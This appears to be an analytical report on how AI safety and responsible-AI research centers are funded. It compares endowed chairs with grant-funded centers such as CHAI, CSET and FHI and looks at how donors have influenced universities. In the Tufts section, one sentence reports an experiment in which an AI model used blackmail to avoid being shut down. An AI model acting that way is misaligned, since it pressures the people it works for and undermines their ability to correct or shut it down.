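Michigan State's endowed professorship in responsible AI is in the business college, and "responsible AI" there mostly means business ethics. The donor, Manoj Saxena, wanted future executives to learn how to build AI systems that are secure, explainable and accountable. He was executive chairman of CognitiveScale, an AI company that would also provide expertise, technology and internships, according to Michigan State University's *Broad College gifted $1M for endowed professorship in responsible artificial intelligence*. A professor could meet these terms well without studying how people might lose control of AI.

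The investment firm Baillie Gifford funds an ethics chair at the University of Edinburgh. The university gave it to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who studies how AI and other technologies reshape people's moral character, according to the university's *Shannon Vallor*. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Ethics of data and AI are focus of appointment* describes the chair as part of a £5 million pledge to support research on new technologies. The university does not appear to have said whether the pledge funds an endowment or a professor's salary for a fixed number of years.

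The foundation of the German retail billionaire Dieter Schwarz funded two associate professorships at the Oxford Internet Institute, which studies the social effects of digital technology. One professor leads a research program on AI in government, and the other leads one on AI and work. The foundation's managing director spoke of "the endowment of these professorships", but the University of Oxford's *Dieter Schwarz Foundation and Oxford announce major research collaboration on artificial intelligence* otherwise says only that the gift "will fund" them. The same gift pays for a hub in the Schwarzman Centre and joint work with a university in Munich, so at least part of it will probably be spent rather than invested.

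Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to CP24's *University of Toronto to create AI role* (2025), but the Hinton Chair does not require its holder to study those dangers. Toronto could appoint somebody who works on alignment or somebody whose research makes AI more powerful. Google's *We’re celebrating Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel-winning legacy with the University of Toronto* describes the chair's purpose as "curiosity-driven, fundamental research", and the university hopes the post will lead to new uses of AI in medicine and engineering and to more startups.

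Georgetown hopes the holder of its AI professorship will work on ethics but does not require it. Lisa Singh, who heads the computer science department, told the student newspaper, The Hoya, that she would like someone who works across disciplines and builds AI tools that improve people's lives.

Cambridge's Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk comes closest to naming catastrophic risks from AI. It belongs to CSER and honors Martin Rees, a co-founder of the center. The donor, Carl Feinberg, made his money from software for financial markets. According to the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, he listed "AI run amok" among the disasters that worry him, along with pandemics, nuclear confrontation and climate change. The professorship covers all global catastrophic risks, so its holder could specialize in volcanoes or viruses instead of AI.

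An endowed post is a big change for CSER, which had relied on grants and gifts since 2012. Rees called it "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University". Feinberg first discussed the gift with Matthew Connelly, the director, whose salary depended on a five-year grant. Cambridge has not said whether future directors will hold the chair, how large the endowment is or whether the university must preserve the capital. If the chair costs about as much as the one in crop science, the endowment will pay for one professor and very little else, and CSER will have to raise money for everyone who works with that professor.

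### New gifts in 2026

The gifts announced in 2026 follow the same pattern. In March, Harvey Mudd College in California created a professorship in AI with money from the Segal family's foundation. The college's *Harvey Mudd Establishes New Endowed Professorship* (2026) connects the post with "human-centered AI" and a laboratory where undergraduates will build and evaluate AI systems. Binghamton University, in New York State, announced a post for a professor in any discipline who uses AI in innovative ways, according to the university's *New endowed professorship at Watson College to focus on artificial intelligence* (2026). The holder need not study AI itself.

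Binghamton University announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, committed $30 million and New York State added $25 million for capital costs, according to *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (Bhrel, 2026). The center aims to advance AI "for the public good", which may or may not include safety research.

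Tufts University, near Boston, received an endowed gift of undisclosed size from an anonymous couple who want to support "responsible computing". The money will pay for research, staff and events, and the university hopes to attract enough further donations to hire five professors in subjects from engineering to nutrition. In Tufts's *A gift to the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence funds university-wide discovery*, the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz discusses an experiment in which an AI model resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, and says Tufts researchers are trying to build provable checks into AI systems. A gift for "responsible" AI can therefore support alignment research, though the donors' published aims are much wider.

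These are only some of the year's gifts, and a donor may have endowed a chair in AI safety elsewhere. The donors also don't seem to include people who became rich at the companies building the most advanced AI. Secunda's money came from Bloomberg, and Simonyi became known for Microsoft's office software decades before the company sold AI models. The anonymous couple at Tufts could be an exception.

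### Safety researchers in broader posts

Some researchers work on AI safety in donor-funded posts with broader titles. The clearest example is at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which the university created after a 2019 gift from the business leaders Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman. In 2024 Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud began five-year terms as Schwartz Reisman Chairs in Technology and Society. Both were already associate professors of computer science at the university, and both also work at the AI company Anthropic.

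Grosse studies how to make deep learning systems safe and aligned. Duvenaud works on the governance of highly capable AI and on tests for dangerous capabilities. David Lie, the new director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, wants it to be the main place in Canada for AI safety research, according to the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*. Grosse said he appreciated "the leadership that donors are showing" in supporting work on catastrophic risks.

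The university has not published how much money comes with each chair. It can change the chairs' research subject every five years. The previous holder, Gillian Hadfield, was the institute's first director, and her term as chair ended when Grosse's and Duvenaud's began. In 2029 Toronto could renew their terms or give the titles to people who study privacy or the future of work, without changing the conditions of the chairs. Grosse and Duvenaud would probably keep their jobs either way, since they had them before they became chairs.

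In Germany, several safety researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which works closely with the city's university, hold what the institute calls "Hector Endowed" posts. The money is not a permanent endowment. Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead* reports that the Hector Foundation, set up by the software entrepreneur Hans-Werner Hector, will provide €100 million over ten years, and the state government will provide another €25 million.

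The posts are open to people in any area of AI. Fellows initially stay for six years and have no teaching duties, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Principal Investigator Positions (m/f/d) as Hector Endowed Fellows*. The institute used one of the posts to hire Maksym Andriushchenko, who started a group on AI safety and alignment in September 2025. He had worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI safety institute. His group tests advanced models and studies how they generalize from their training data, according to the Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. Jonas Geiping leads another group on safety and efficiency in machine learning, according to the German science news service idw.

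Tübingen therefore has more people working directly on AI safety than most of the universities with endowed chairs, but it may not keep them. One of the institute's researchers told Cyber Valley that they were leaving for a professorship at ETH Zurich. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Andriushchenko was still leading his group in June 2026, when he co-founded a security startup. If the ten years of Hector support began in 2022, the funding will run out at about the time a fellow who starts a six-year term in 2026 finishes.

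## Do endowed centers last longer than grant-funded ones?

There is little evidence on whether endowed AI safety centers last longer than grant-funded ones. They should, because a permanent endowment has no end date, while grants must be renewed. But few centers have a permanent endowment, and most of those with large gifts are less than ten years old, so a ten-year grant would not yet have run out. The centers that have lasted longest relied on grants or on repeated gifts from one donor.

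### Berkeley, Georgetown and the Uehiro center

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to build AI systems that people can keep under control. It started in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, with a core grant of $5,555,550 over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in January 2021, about seven months before it was due to end. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the new grant as $11,955,246 over another five years, which is about $2.4 million a year and more than double the first grant. If the second term began when Open Philanthropy made the award, it ended in early 2026.

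Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in Washington, advises policymakers on AI and national security. It is part of the Walsh School of Foreign Service, and Georgetown described it at the start as the largest American center on AI and policy. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a five-year grant of $55 million in January 2019. The same funder later added $42 million, which CSET says brought its total funding from all sources to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. By then it had over 50 full-time staff.

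That is roughly $14 million a year. Georgetown would have needed an endowment of about $360 million to provide as much at a spending rate of 4 percent, slightly more than Schwarzman gave MIT for a whole college. Grants let CSET become large within a few years but left it dependent on funders outside the university, and the money it had announced lasted only through 2025. Neither CSET nor CHAI appears to have announced that it is closing.

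The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics had a smaller and steadier source of money. Japan's Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education funded an Oxford chair in practical ethics in 2002 and the center a year later, according to St Anne's College. The center studied AI alongside medicine and other new technologies. In October 2024 the foundation made a large new gift, and the Uehiro Oxford Institute replaced the center. The gift supports postdocs, senior appointments and graduate scholarships, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Humanities launches new institute to tackle contemporary ethical issues* (2024). The university does not appear to have said how large the gift was or whether any of it is a permanent endowment.

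The new institute reports to Oxford's Humanities Division, whereas the old center was in the Faculty of Philosophy. Cherwell's *New Oxford ethics institute aims to answer ‘how should we live?’* (2024) attributes the move to the number of disciplines involved. The faculty had closed FHI less than six months earlier, but nobody seems to have publicly linked the two decisions.

The Uehiro center lasted 21 years in that faculty, two more than FHI. Its donor kept giving, and it worked on practical ethics, which a philosophy faculty could easily see as part of its own field. As long as a donor keeps giving, the gifts can do much of what an endowment does.

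### Ten centers compared

| Center | Started | Main kind of money | Host | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uehiro, Oxford | 2003 | One foundation's gifts, terms not public | Faculty of Philosophy, then Humanities Division | Continues as an institute |
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | Core and project grants | Faculty of Philosophy | Closed April 2024 |
| Oxford Martin School | 2005 | Permanent endowment, plus later gifts for projects | University of Oxford | Open |
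| CSER, Cambridge | 2012 | Grants and gifts, with an endowed chair added later | CRASSH at first, now the Institute for Technology and Humanity | Open |
| CFI, Cambridge | 2016 | Ten-year core grant | Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023 | Open, though the grant has probably ended |
| CHAI, Berkeley | 2016 | Two five-year core grants | University of California, Berkeley | No known closure |
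| GPI, Oxford | 2018 | Fixed-term grants | Faculty of Philosophy | Closed July 2025 |
| CSET, Georgetown | 2019 | Core grants | Walsh School of Foreign Service | No known closure |
| Schwartz Reisman Institute, Toronto | 2019 | Large gift, terms not public | University of Toronto | Open |
| Institute for Ethics in AI, Oxford | 2020 | Naming gift, share for the institute not public | Faculty of Philosophy | Open |

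Two of the six centers that relied mainly on grants have closed, and none of the other four has. This is weak evidence that endowments help centers last, because if two of the ten closed at random, both would be grant-funded one time in three. Also, only the Oxford Martin School is known to have started with a permanent endowment, and it mainly pays for research by other groups.

The host explains the closures slightly better than the funding does. Both closed centers were in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which has hosted four of the ten. If two of the ten had closed at random, both would have been in that faculty about 13 percent of the time, so this isn't strong evidence either. But FHI closed with much of its largest grant unspent, so at least one of the closures had little to do with a shortage of money.

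The six grant-funded centers have operated for a combined total of about 68 years, and two have closed. That is a rate of about 3 percent a year, though with so few closures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 11 percent. A center with a 3 percent yearly risk of closing would have a slightly better than even chance of lasting 21 years, as the Oxford Martin School has, so the school's survival doesn't show that its endowment protected it.

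More cases would not entirely solve the problem, because universities don't accept endowments at random. Oxford's matching scheme, for instance, favors subjects the university expects to want in ten years. Centers with endowments might therefore outlast the others even if the endowments made no difference.

### After ten years of government money

Better evidence comes from Engineering Research Centers, which have little to do with AI safety. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of science outside medicine, has supported these university groups since 1985. They work with companies on technologies such as data storage and surgical robots. The NSF funds a successful center for ten years (originally eleven), then stops. The end date is known from the start, and the program has run long enough to show what happens after the funding ends.

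*Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) reports that 27 of the 33 centers that had reached the end of their funding, or 82 percent, were still running in January 2010. Williams and Lewis sent questionnaires to the directors of all 33, and 26 replied. By 2019, 39 of 47 such centers, or 83 percent, were still running, according to the ERC Association's *Major Impacts on Academic Engineering*, a chapter of the program's history.

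These figures make the centers look somewhat safer than they were, because they leave out any that lost their NSF funding early. Of the 21 centers founded between 1985 and 1990, three failed a review in their third year and the NSF cut off a fourth because of malfeasance. All six of the centers that disappeared after completing their funding also came from this group. That leaves 11 of the original 21 still running in 2010, between 20 and 25 years after they opened. The loss works out at about 3 percent a year, much the same as for the grant-funded AI centers. (One of the six is a doubtful case. MIT's bioprocess center seems to count as closed, but it merged into a second NSF center at MIT that was still active.)

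More than 80 percent of the surviving centers had less money than before, and two were down to one or two faculty members. The median center had about $2 million a year, and a few rich ones raised the average to about $6 million. Directors spent more of their time looking for money, and most centers took on more short-term, applied projects for companies. Basic research and administration were among the hardest things to keep funding.

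An AI safety center could fare worse than these engineering centers. NSF money had made up between a third and a half of a typical engineering center's income, while Open Philanthropy supplied most of CSET's. Engineering centers also had companies willing to pay for some of their research, and few companies outside the AI industry have a similar reason to pay for work on AI risk. But a policy center or a group of philosophers needs no laboratories, so it can survive on less.

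Directors of the centers that disbanded gave several reasons. Some centers lacked funding, and some had depended on a semiconductor industry that cut its support for university research. Other directors blamed their universities, which wanted fewer centers or, in one case, went back on a promise to share royalties from spin-off companies. The NSF centers that did well tended to have a committed university, a core of interested faculty, and courses that the university valued enough to keep. Applications to the NSF for a second award usually failed. Only three centers won one, and only one of those completed a full second term.

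The ERC Association's *Life After NSF* (2014) advises directors to ask for permanent funding in years four to six, while the university and its partners are still excited about the center. After ten years, it warns, "the mood may well shift". After NSF support ended, universities typically gave centers between $50,000 and $1 million a year in cash, equipment, administrators' time or a share of research overheads.

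The University of Maryland's center won its own line in the state budget, which is among the most permanent forms of public funding. Even so, it often bore a larger share of spending cuts than the departments around it, and the ERC Association wrote in 2014 that the center's staff had shrunk over the past decade.

None of this evidence compares endowed centers with unendowed ones, so it can't show what an endowment would have added. It does suggest that a center that lasts the full term of a ten-year grant usually survives the end of the grant. An endowment might do more to keep a center from shrinking or shifting toward work that companies will pay for than to keep it open.

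### Long funding and the quality of research

Long-term funding might also improve the research itself. In the best-known test of this, *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two groups of American life scientists with similar early careers. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a very rich research charity, had appointed the 73 scientists in the first group in the mid-1990s. The second group was 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research funder.

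In the period the economists studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded scientists for five years at a time and usually renewed them at least once. It let them change direction, was fairly lenient at the first review, and phased out funding for anyone it dropped. NIH grants were typically shorter and paid for a defined project, and a scientist whose project disappointed could lose funding abruptly.

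The scientists were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the economists gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records looked like those of the Howard Hughes scientists. After this adjustment, the Howard Hughes scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent for citations. They also had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect more hits and more flops if secure scientists took bigger risks.

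The study doesn't isolate the effect of time, though. Howard Hughes scientists also got more money, more freedom and a famous name on their CVs, and the institute's reviewers may have spotted promise that wasn't visible in earlier publications. The scientists received five-year terms from a patient funder rather than a permanent endowment, which is closer to the grants that CHAI received. The results support Sandberg's view that research on unusual questions needs time and freedom, but they give no reason to think that an endowment produces better work than a generous ten-year grant.

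### How long-term money can fail

A well-funded center may be unable to spend its money if its host stops it from hiring, as FHI's host faculty did. Even when the host cooperates, funding that looks secure may shrink or never arrive.

The value of an endowment depends on markets. In the year to June 2009, after the financial crisis, American university endowments lost nearly 19 percent on average, according to that year's survey by NACUBO and Commonfund. Unless the market recovered, a center's payout would eventually fall by the same share. With a fixed ten-year grant, the funder bears this risk directly and would normally still pay the center what it had promised.

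Taxes are a newer threat in the United States. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax on the investment income of rich private universities, which had been a flat 1.4 percent. For tax years beginning in 2026 or later, the rate depends on the size of the endowment per student. It is 1.4 percent between $500,000 and $750,000, 4 percent up to $2 million, and 8 percent above that. Public universities such as Berkeley are exempt, as are universities with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students. Georgetown's endowment per student is too small to be taxed.

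The tax is a modest but permanent cost for a center at one of the richest universities. Suppose the university's investments earn 7 percent a year before inflation. An 8 percent tax takes at most 0.56 percentage points of that return, up from about 0.1 points under the old rate. If the endowment would otherwise just keep up with inflation, the extra tax would leave its payout about 11 percent lower in real terms after 25 years. The university could protect the center by paying the tax from other funds, but would then have less to spend elsewhere.

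Grants can disappear much faster. The FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes, got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June 2022, according to Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that the fund would probably not honor its commitments, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute. University projects had received more than $13 million. Korbinian Kettnaker, who was studying the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, told Reuters that he had to abandon his PhD.

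Researchers who had already received their money weren't safe either. American bankruptcy law can require people to return payments made in the 90 days before a company files, according to Reuters. Universities may also come under pressure to return older gifts. FTX alleged in a lawsuit that Stanford University had received about $5.5 million from FTX-related entities between November 2021 and May 2022, well before the 90-day period. Stanford said it would return all of it, as Pollard and Randles (2023) report in *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*. Most of that money was for work on pandemics, not AI. An endowment protects a center if its donor loses interest, but a permanent endowment from the same source would have been no safer than these gifts, because the money could still have turned out to belong to somebody else.

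Many large donations begin as pledges, which donors can revise. Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison was expected to invest £10 billion over a decade in the Ellison Institute of Technology, a for-profit research organization in Oxford that is separate from the university. By November 2025 he had committed only £2 billion, according to Cherwell's *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* (2025). The institute had also cut its 10 to 20 projects to a handful, dropping pandemic preparedness but keeping AI and robotics.

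Ellison has also revised his plans upward. Times Higher Education's *Ellison invests a further £890 million in Oxford science campus* reports that he agreed to spend that sum on a much larger campus. His institute hasn't cut its payments to the university either. In December 2024 the University of Oxford (2024) announced that it would receive at least £130 million under a formal alliance. Cherwell reports that the institute was still paying £20 million a year, plus a single payment of £30 million for scholarships. Five years of the annual payments plus the scholarship money would total £130 million. The institute seems to have kept to the signed agreement even though the much larger projection shrank.

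In June 2005 Ellison announced a $115 million gift to Harvard for a new global health institute, but he withdrew it a year later. By then Harvard had put off plans to hire 130 people and dismissed three senior staff it had already hired, according to The Harvard Crimson. Grove's *Will billionaire tech donors move fast and fix things in research?* (2026) quotes Santa Ono, who now runs the Oxford institute, describing Ellison's money there as "patient capital" but also as a "strategic investment" rather than philanthropy. Even patient investors usually expect a return. A university planning a center should probably count only the money it has received or has a binding contract for.

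### The case for spending sooner

Some donors would not want an AI safety center to last a century, even if it could. They expect AI to become powerful enough within years to settle much of humanity's future, and research that arrives after that may be too late to help. Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer made a version of this argument in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), which models how quickly funders should spend if money can either earn a return or build up research and influence before advanced AI arrives. They tentatively concluded that funders concerned about AI risk should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases as much as 35 percent. A permanent endowment that pays out 4 percent a year is below that range.

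A simpler calculation shows what a donor to a single center has to believe. Let *G* be the gift, and let *p* be the chance, the same every year, that the center closes or its work loses its point. The center receives its first payment at once, and the chance that it is still open and useful *t* years later is (1 − *p*)^*t*. The endowment pays 0.04*G* a year for as long as this lasts, so the total it can be expected to deliver is

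0.04*G* × [1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + …] = 0.04*G* / *p*.

A ten-year grant pays 0.1*G* a year and stops after the tenth payment, so its expected total is

0.1*G* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^10] / *p*.

The endowment delivers more if 0.04 is greater than 0.1 × [1 − (1 − *p*)^10], which means that (1 − *p*)^10 must be greater than 0.6. In other words, the center needs a better than 60 percent chance of still being open and useful in ten years. That corresponds to a yearly risk of just under 5 percent. For a gift of £10 million, the expected totals are:

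| Yearly risk | Endowment | Ten-year grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | £40.0 million | £9.6 million |
| 2% | £20.0 million | £9.1 million |
| 5% | £8.0 million | £8.0 million |
| 10% | £4.0 million | £6.5 million |
| 20% | £2.0 million | £4.5 million |

The grant-funded AI centers and the early engineering centers both closed at a rate of about 3 percent a year. If a new center faces a similar risk, the grant becomes the better choice once the donor sees an additional risk of about 2 percent a year that AI will make the work pointless, or about 18 percent over ten years. A donor who doubts that decisive AI progress will come within a decade may therefore still have reason to prefer the grant. But some of those centers closed because they ran out of money, which is less likely to happen to an endowed center. At a university that is fully committed to the subject, the risk of closure might be 1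 percent a year or lower, and the donor would need to see a higher chance of AI making the work pointless to choose the grant.

These calculations assume that the endowment keeps up with inflation and that the grant earns nothing before it is spent. If the university receives the whole gift at the start and earns 4 percent a year above inflation on the unspent part, the break-even risk falls to about 3.8 percent. That figure is the same whether the gift is spent over five years or twenty, because the donor is weighing a 4 percent return for waiting against the risk that waiting makes the money useless.

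The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. If the next ten years are the most dangerous, a center that survives them may face much less risk afterwards, which favors the endowment. The calculation also leaves out what happens to money the center can no longer use. The university may be able to put a leftover endowment toward related work, while a funder that gets back unspent grant money can spend it on something more urgent.

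Uncertainty about *p* can change whether the endowment or the grant has the higher expected total. Suppose a donor thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent. The donor should average the expected totals at those two risks, which gives £21 million for the endowment and £7 million for the grant. The endowment's average is higher because it could go on paying for a century if the risk is low. Averaging the risks instead, to 10.5 percent, wrongly favors the grant, by £6.4 million to £3.8 million.

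But nearly all of that advantage comes from money spent decades from now, and the calculation treats £1 million of research in 2090 as being as useful as £1 million in 2027. People who favor spending sooner would reject that assumption, because early research can train the people who do the later research and shape laws and technical standards before they become hard to change. Someone who thinks societies will argue about AI for as long as they have it, though, could reasonably count the later money in full.

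A donor may also split the gift. With £5 million in a permanent endowment and £5 million spent over ten years, a center would have £700,000 a year for the first decade and £200,000 a year after that. The £200,000 would be enough to keep a senior professor, who could look for more money. CSER arrived at a similar arrangement without planning it. It has one endowed chair and relies on grants for almost everything else.

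## Are endowed centers more independent of donors and universities?

A completed endowment removes a donor's simplest means of pressure, which is to stop paying, though donors sometimes keep a say in how the university uses the money, as they did at Princeton and Yale. The center also has less need to please future funders. An endowment protects the center much less from its own university, which holds the money and employs the staff.

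### Donors, next funders and hosts

A center that is independent of its current donor may still depend on its host university or on future funders it hopes to attract. The table compares these pressures across four types of funding.

| Kind of money | Current donor | Next funder | Host university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed endowment | Has only the rights in the gift agreement, but may give again | Matters little if the payout covers most costs | Holds the money, which the center cannot take elsewhere |
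| Gift paid in installments | May be able to withhold the rest | Matters more as the last payment approaches | Holds whatever the donor has paid so far |
| Core grant | Can set conditions and review progress | Matters a great deal in the last two or three years | Controls hiring, though the funder may follow a team that leaves |
| Renewable project grants | Approves each topic in advance | Always matters, but there are usually several | Controls hiring, though researchers can often move their grants |

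Donors most often exert influence by choosing the topic, because they decide what a gift is for before anyone signs the agreement. The agreement may also give them a role in appointments or seats on an advisory board. A donor who pays year by year can also stop paying. Imperial Tobacco, for example, stopped sponsoring an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring criminal charges against a drugstore chain for selling tobacco to a minor, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020).

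The donor can no longer do this once the endowment is complete, but the university may still hope for another gift. Suppose a £10 million endowment pays a center £400,000 a year, and the donor is considering giving another £10 million. If a critical paper would cut the chance of the second gift from 30 percent to 10 percent, the expected cost of publishing it is £2 million, or five years of payouts. The vice-chancellor may worry about this more than the center's director does, since the donor might also be considering gifts to other departments.

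A center depends less on future funders when its endowment covers more of its budget. CSER's endowed chair pays for one professor, so the center still has to please other funders. FHI's work for the insurer Amlin is a well-documented case of an AI safety center choosing research because it needed the money.

An endowment can make a center more dependent on its host. Oxford's philosophy faculty could have frozen hiring at an endowed institute just as it did at FHI, and anyone who left, as FHI's governance team did, would have had to leave the endowment behind. Researchers who leave a university may also lose access to formal ethics review. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts on AI safety and ethics, some of whom said the lack of such review at nonprofits and companies hinders research on human subjects. One nonprofit manager dealt with this by funding student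 fellowships at universities.

### A family foundation at Princeton

The largest of these disputes concerned a permanent endowment that was more than 40 years old. In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave $35 million to train graduate students at Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School for public service. A separate Robertson Foundation held the money, and its board oversaw the spending. Princeton chose four of the seven trustees and the family chose the other three.

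The family sued in 2002, after her son William opposed a plan to have Princeton's investment company manage the money. The other two members of the foundation's investment committee supported the plan, according to Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008). William also argued that Princeton had not used the money for its intended purpose. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, he wrote that the gift had failed to achieve his parents' aim of recruiting, preparing and placing graduates in government.

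The investment company took over management of the fund in 2004. By June 2008 the fund had grown from $561 million to just over $900 million, even after the school withdrew $22 million to $33 million a year, or about 4 percent. The two sides settled that December, before a trial expected in 2009, so no court decided whether Princeton had misused the gift.

The settlement dissolved the foundation and moved its assets into a restricted fund that Princeton alone controls. In return, $40 million went to a family foundation to cover legal fees, and another $50 million was to go to a new charity that prepares students for government service. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson lawsuit settled* puts the fund's value at the time of the settlement, after the financial crisis, at $700 million or more, so the $90 million was up to 13 percent of it. Princeton also had its own legal costs.

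Both sides said they had won. Shirley Tilghman, Princeton's president, said the university now had "full authority to make academic judgments" about the money, according to Princeton University. The family called the settlement "more than a slap on the wrist" for Princeton. The university said in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Why the University settled* that it had offered similar terms earlier, when the family wanted roughly ten times as much.

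The donor family kept seats on the board and had grounds to sue, so the endowment did not make the school independent of its donors. But those rights also let the family challenge the university. A center that is only part of a university can't sue its host for spending an endowment on something else. A regulator, an attorney general or a donor who kept some rights would have to sue instead. Removing the donor's rights may therefore leave the center with fewer defenders if the host breaks the agreement.

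### An unused bylaw at Yale

Yale's Brady-Johnson Program in Grand Strategy teaches statecraft and politics to about 20 to 25 students a year. Two alumni, the former Treasury secretary Nicholas Brady and the businessman Charles Johnson, endowed it in 2006, according to Yale Daily News. Johnson later gave Yale $250 million for other purposes, the largest donation in the university's history.

The historian Beverly Gage became director in 2017 and added material on domestic policy and social movements. In November 2020 Bryan Garsten, a political scientist who also taught in the program, published a newspaper article titled "How to Protect America from the Next Donald Trump". Brady complained, and over the next four months the donors pressed for an advisory board. Duke Law reports that the program's bylaws already provided for one, but nobody had enforced that provision. The administration told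 Gage that conservatives chosen by the donors, including Henry Kissinger, would dominate the board.

Gage resigned as director in March 2021, and The New York Times reported her reasons that September. "This is not a pay-to-play institution," she said, according to Yale Daily News' *After donor pressure, Beverly Gage resigns as Grand Strategy director*. President Peter Salovey apologized, the faculty senate promised an investigation, and Yale set up a committee to examine its gift policies.

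Much of this account comes from Gage, but Salovey's apology supports it. Brady and Johnson could put pressure on Yale even though they had endowed the program 14 years earlier. They had a clause that everyone had ignored while relations were good, and Johnson was one of Yale's biggest donors. There is no record of whether Yale was thinking of future gifts. Gage kept her history professorship after she resigned from the program, which is an important protection, but the professorship did not protect her control of the program.

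### Seats on hiring committees at George Mason

George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, accepted gifts between 2003 and 2011 that paid for professors linked to its free-market Mercatus Center. The Charles Koch Foundation, which gives to libertarian and conservative causes, was one of the donors. The foundation describes its gifts as three grants that have since expired, so they were not a permanent endowment.

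Under agreements from 2007 and 2009, the foundation chose two of the five members of the committee that evaluated candidates for a professorship, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Not Just Koch Money*. It also appointed people to advisory boards that reviewed the professors' performance. The boards could recommend firing a professor who fell below the agreed standards, CBS News reports.

The agreements became public in 2018 through a records request. Ángel Cabrera, who had become president after the university signed them, told staff that the agreements "did not give donors control over academic decisions". Under the terms of all but the earliest, the university's own procedures determined the final decision on appointments. Even so, he wrote that the agreements did not meet the "standards of academic independence" he expected of any gift. FIRE, a free-speech group that published parts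 of his email, disclosed that it also receives money from the Koch Foundation.

John Hardin, the foundation's director of university relations, replied in *Statement from John Hardin Regarding the Recent Press Surrounding the Expired Grants* (2018) that reports of donors having a say in hiring or firing were "not accurate". He is right that the foundation could not appoint or dismiss anyone by itself. But a donor with two of five votes needs to persuade only one other member, and candidates the donor dislikes may never reach the university's final procedures. The public reports do not identify any professor whose appointment the foundation's members forced through or blocked.

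Cabrera ordered a review of the university's agreements, and a committee found problems in nearly 30 of the hundreds it examined, according to AP's *George Mason tightens donor rules after uproar over Koch*. The university then changed its rules. Campaigners objected that the review left out affiliated but separate organizations such as the Mercatus Center.

### Facebook's installments in Munich

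In January 2019 Facebook announced $7.5 million for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The money was to be spent over five years rather than held as an endowment, although Bloomberg's article was titled *Facebook Endows AI Ethics Institute at German University TUM*. Facebook said it would also "help offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals".

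TUM maintained that the €6.5 million donation came without conditions. When a Green member of the Bavarian parliament asked the state government about the contract's terms, the science ministry admitted that it did not have the text (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). The ministry still ruled out any influence by Facebook, based on what TUM had told it. It added that TUM's codes of conduct applied and that an independent international advisory board would help protect the research agenda.

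The German press later obtained the gift letter. It allowed Facebook to stop paying after the first $1.5 million without giving a reason and required Christoph Lütge, a TUM professor of business ethics, to head the institute, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of an encyclopedia article on the TUM school that houses the institute. If that summary is correct, Facebook had no right to choose research topics, but it had a say in who led the institute and could withhold four-fifths of the money, so the ministry's assurance was too strong. There is no public evidence that Facebook used its power to withhold money or changed any of the institute's research.

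Lütge defended the arrangement in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*, saying that the institute could spend the money freely and was looking for other backers. He also thought its temporary posts would reduce the pressure to get more money from Facebook. This is partly right, since TUM would not have to keep paying permanent staff after the five years ended. But the researchers would then need new jobs, and a director who wanted to keep them would have a reason to stay on good terms with Facebook.

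### Industry money and research findings

None of these four cases shows that a donor changed a study's results, and nobody appears to have compared the findings of endowed and grant-funded AI centers. The closest research is about money from technology companies, and most of it counts financial ties without testing their effects.

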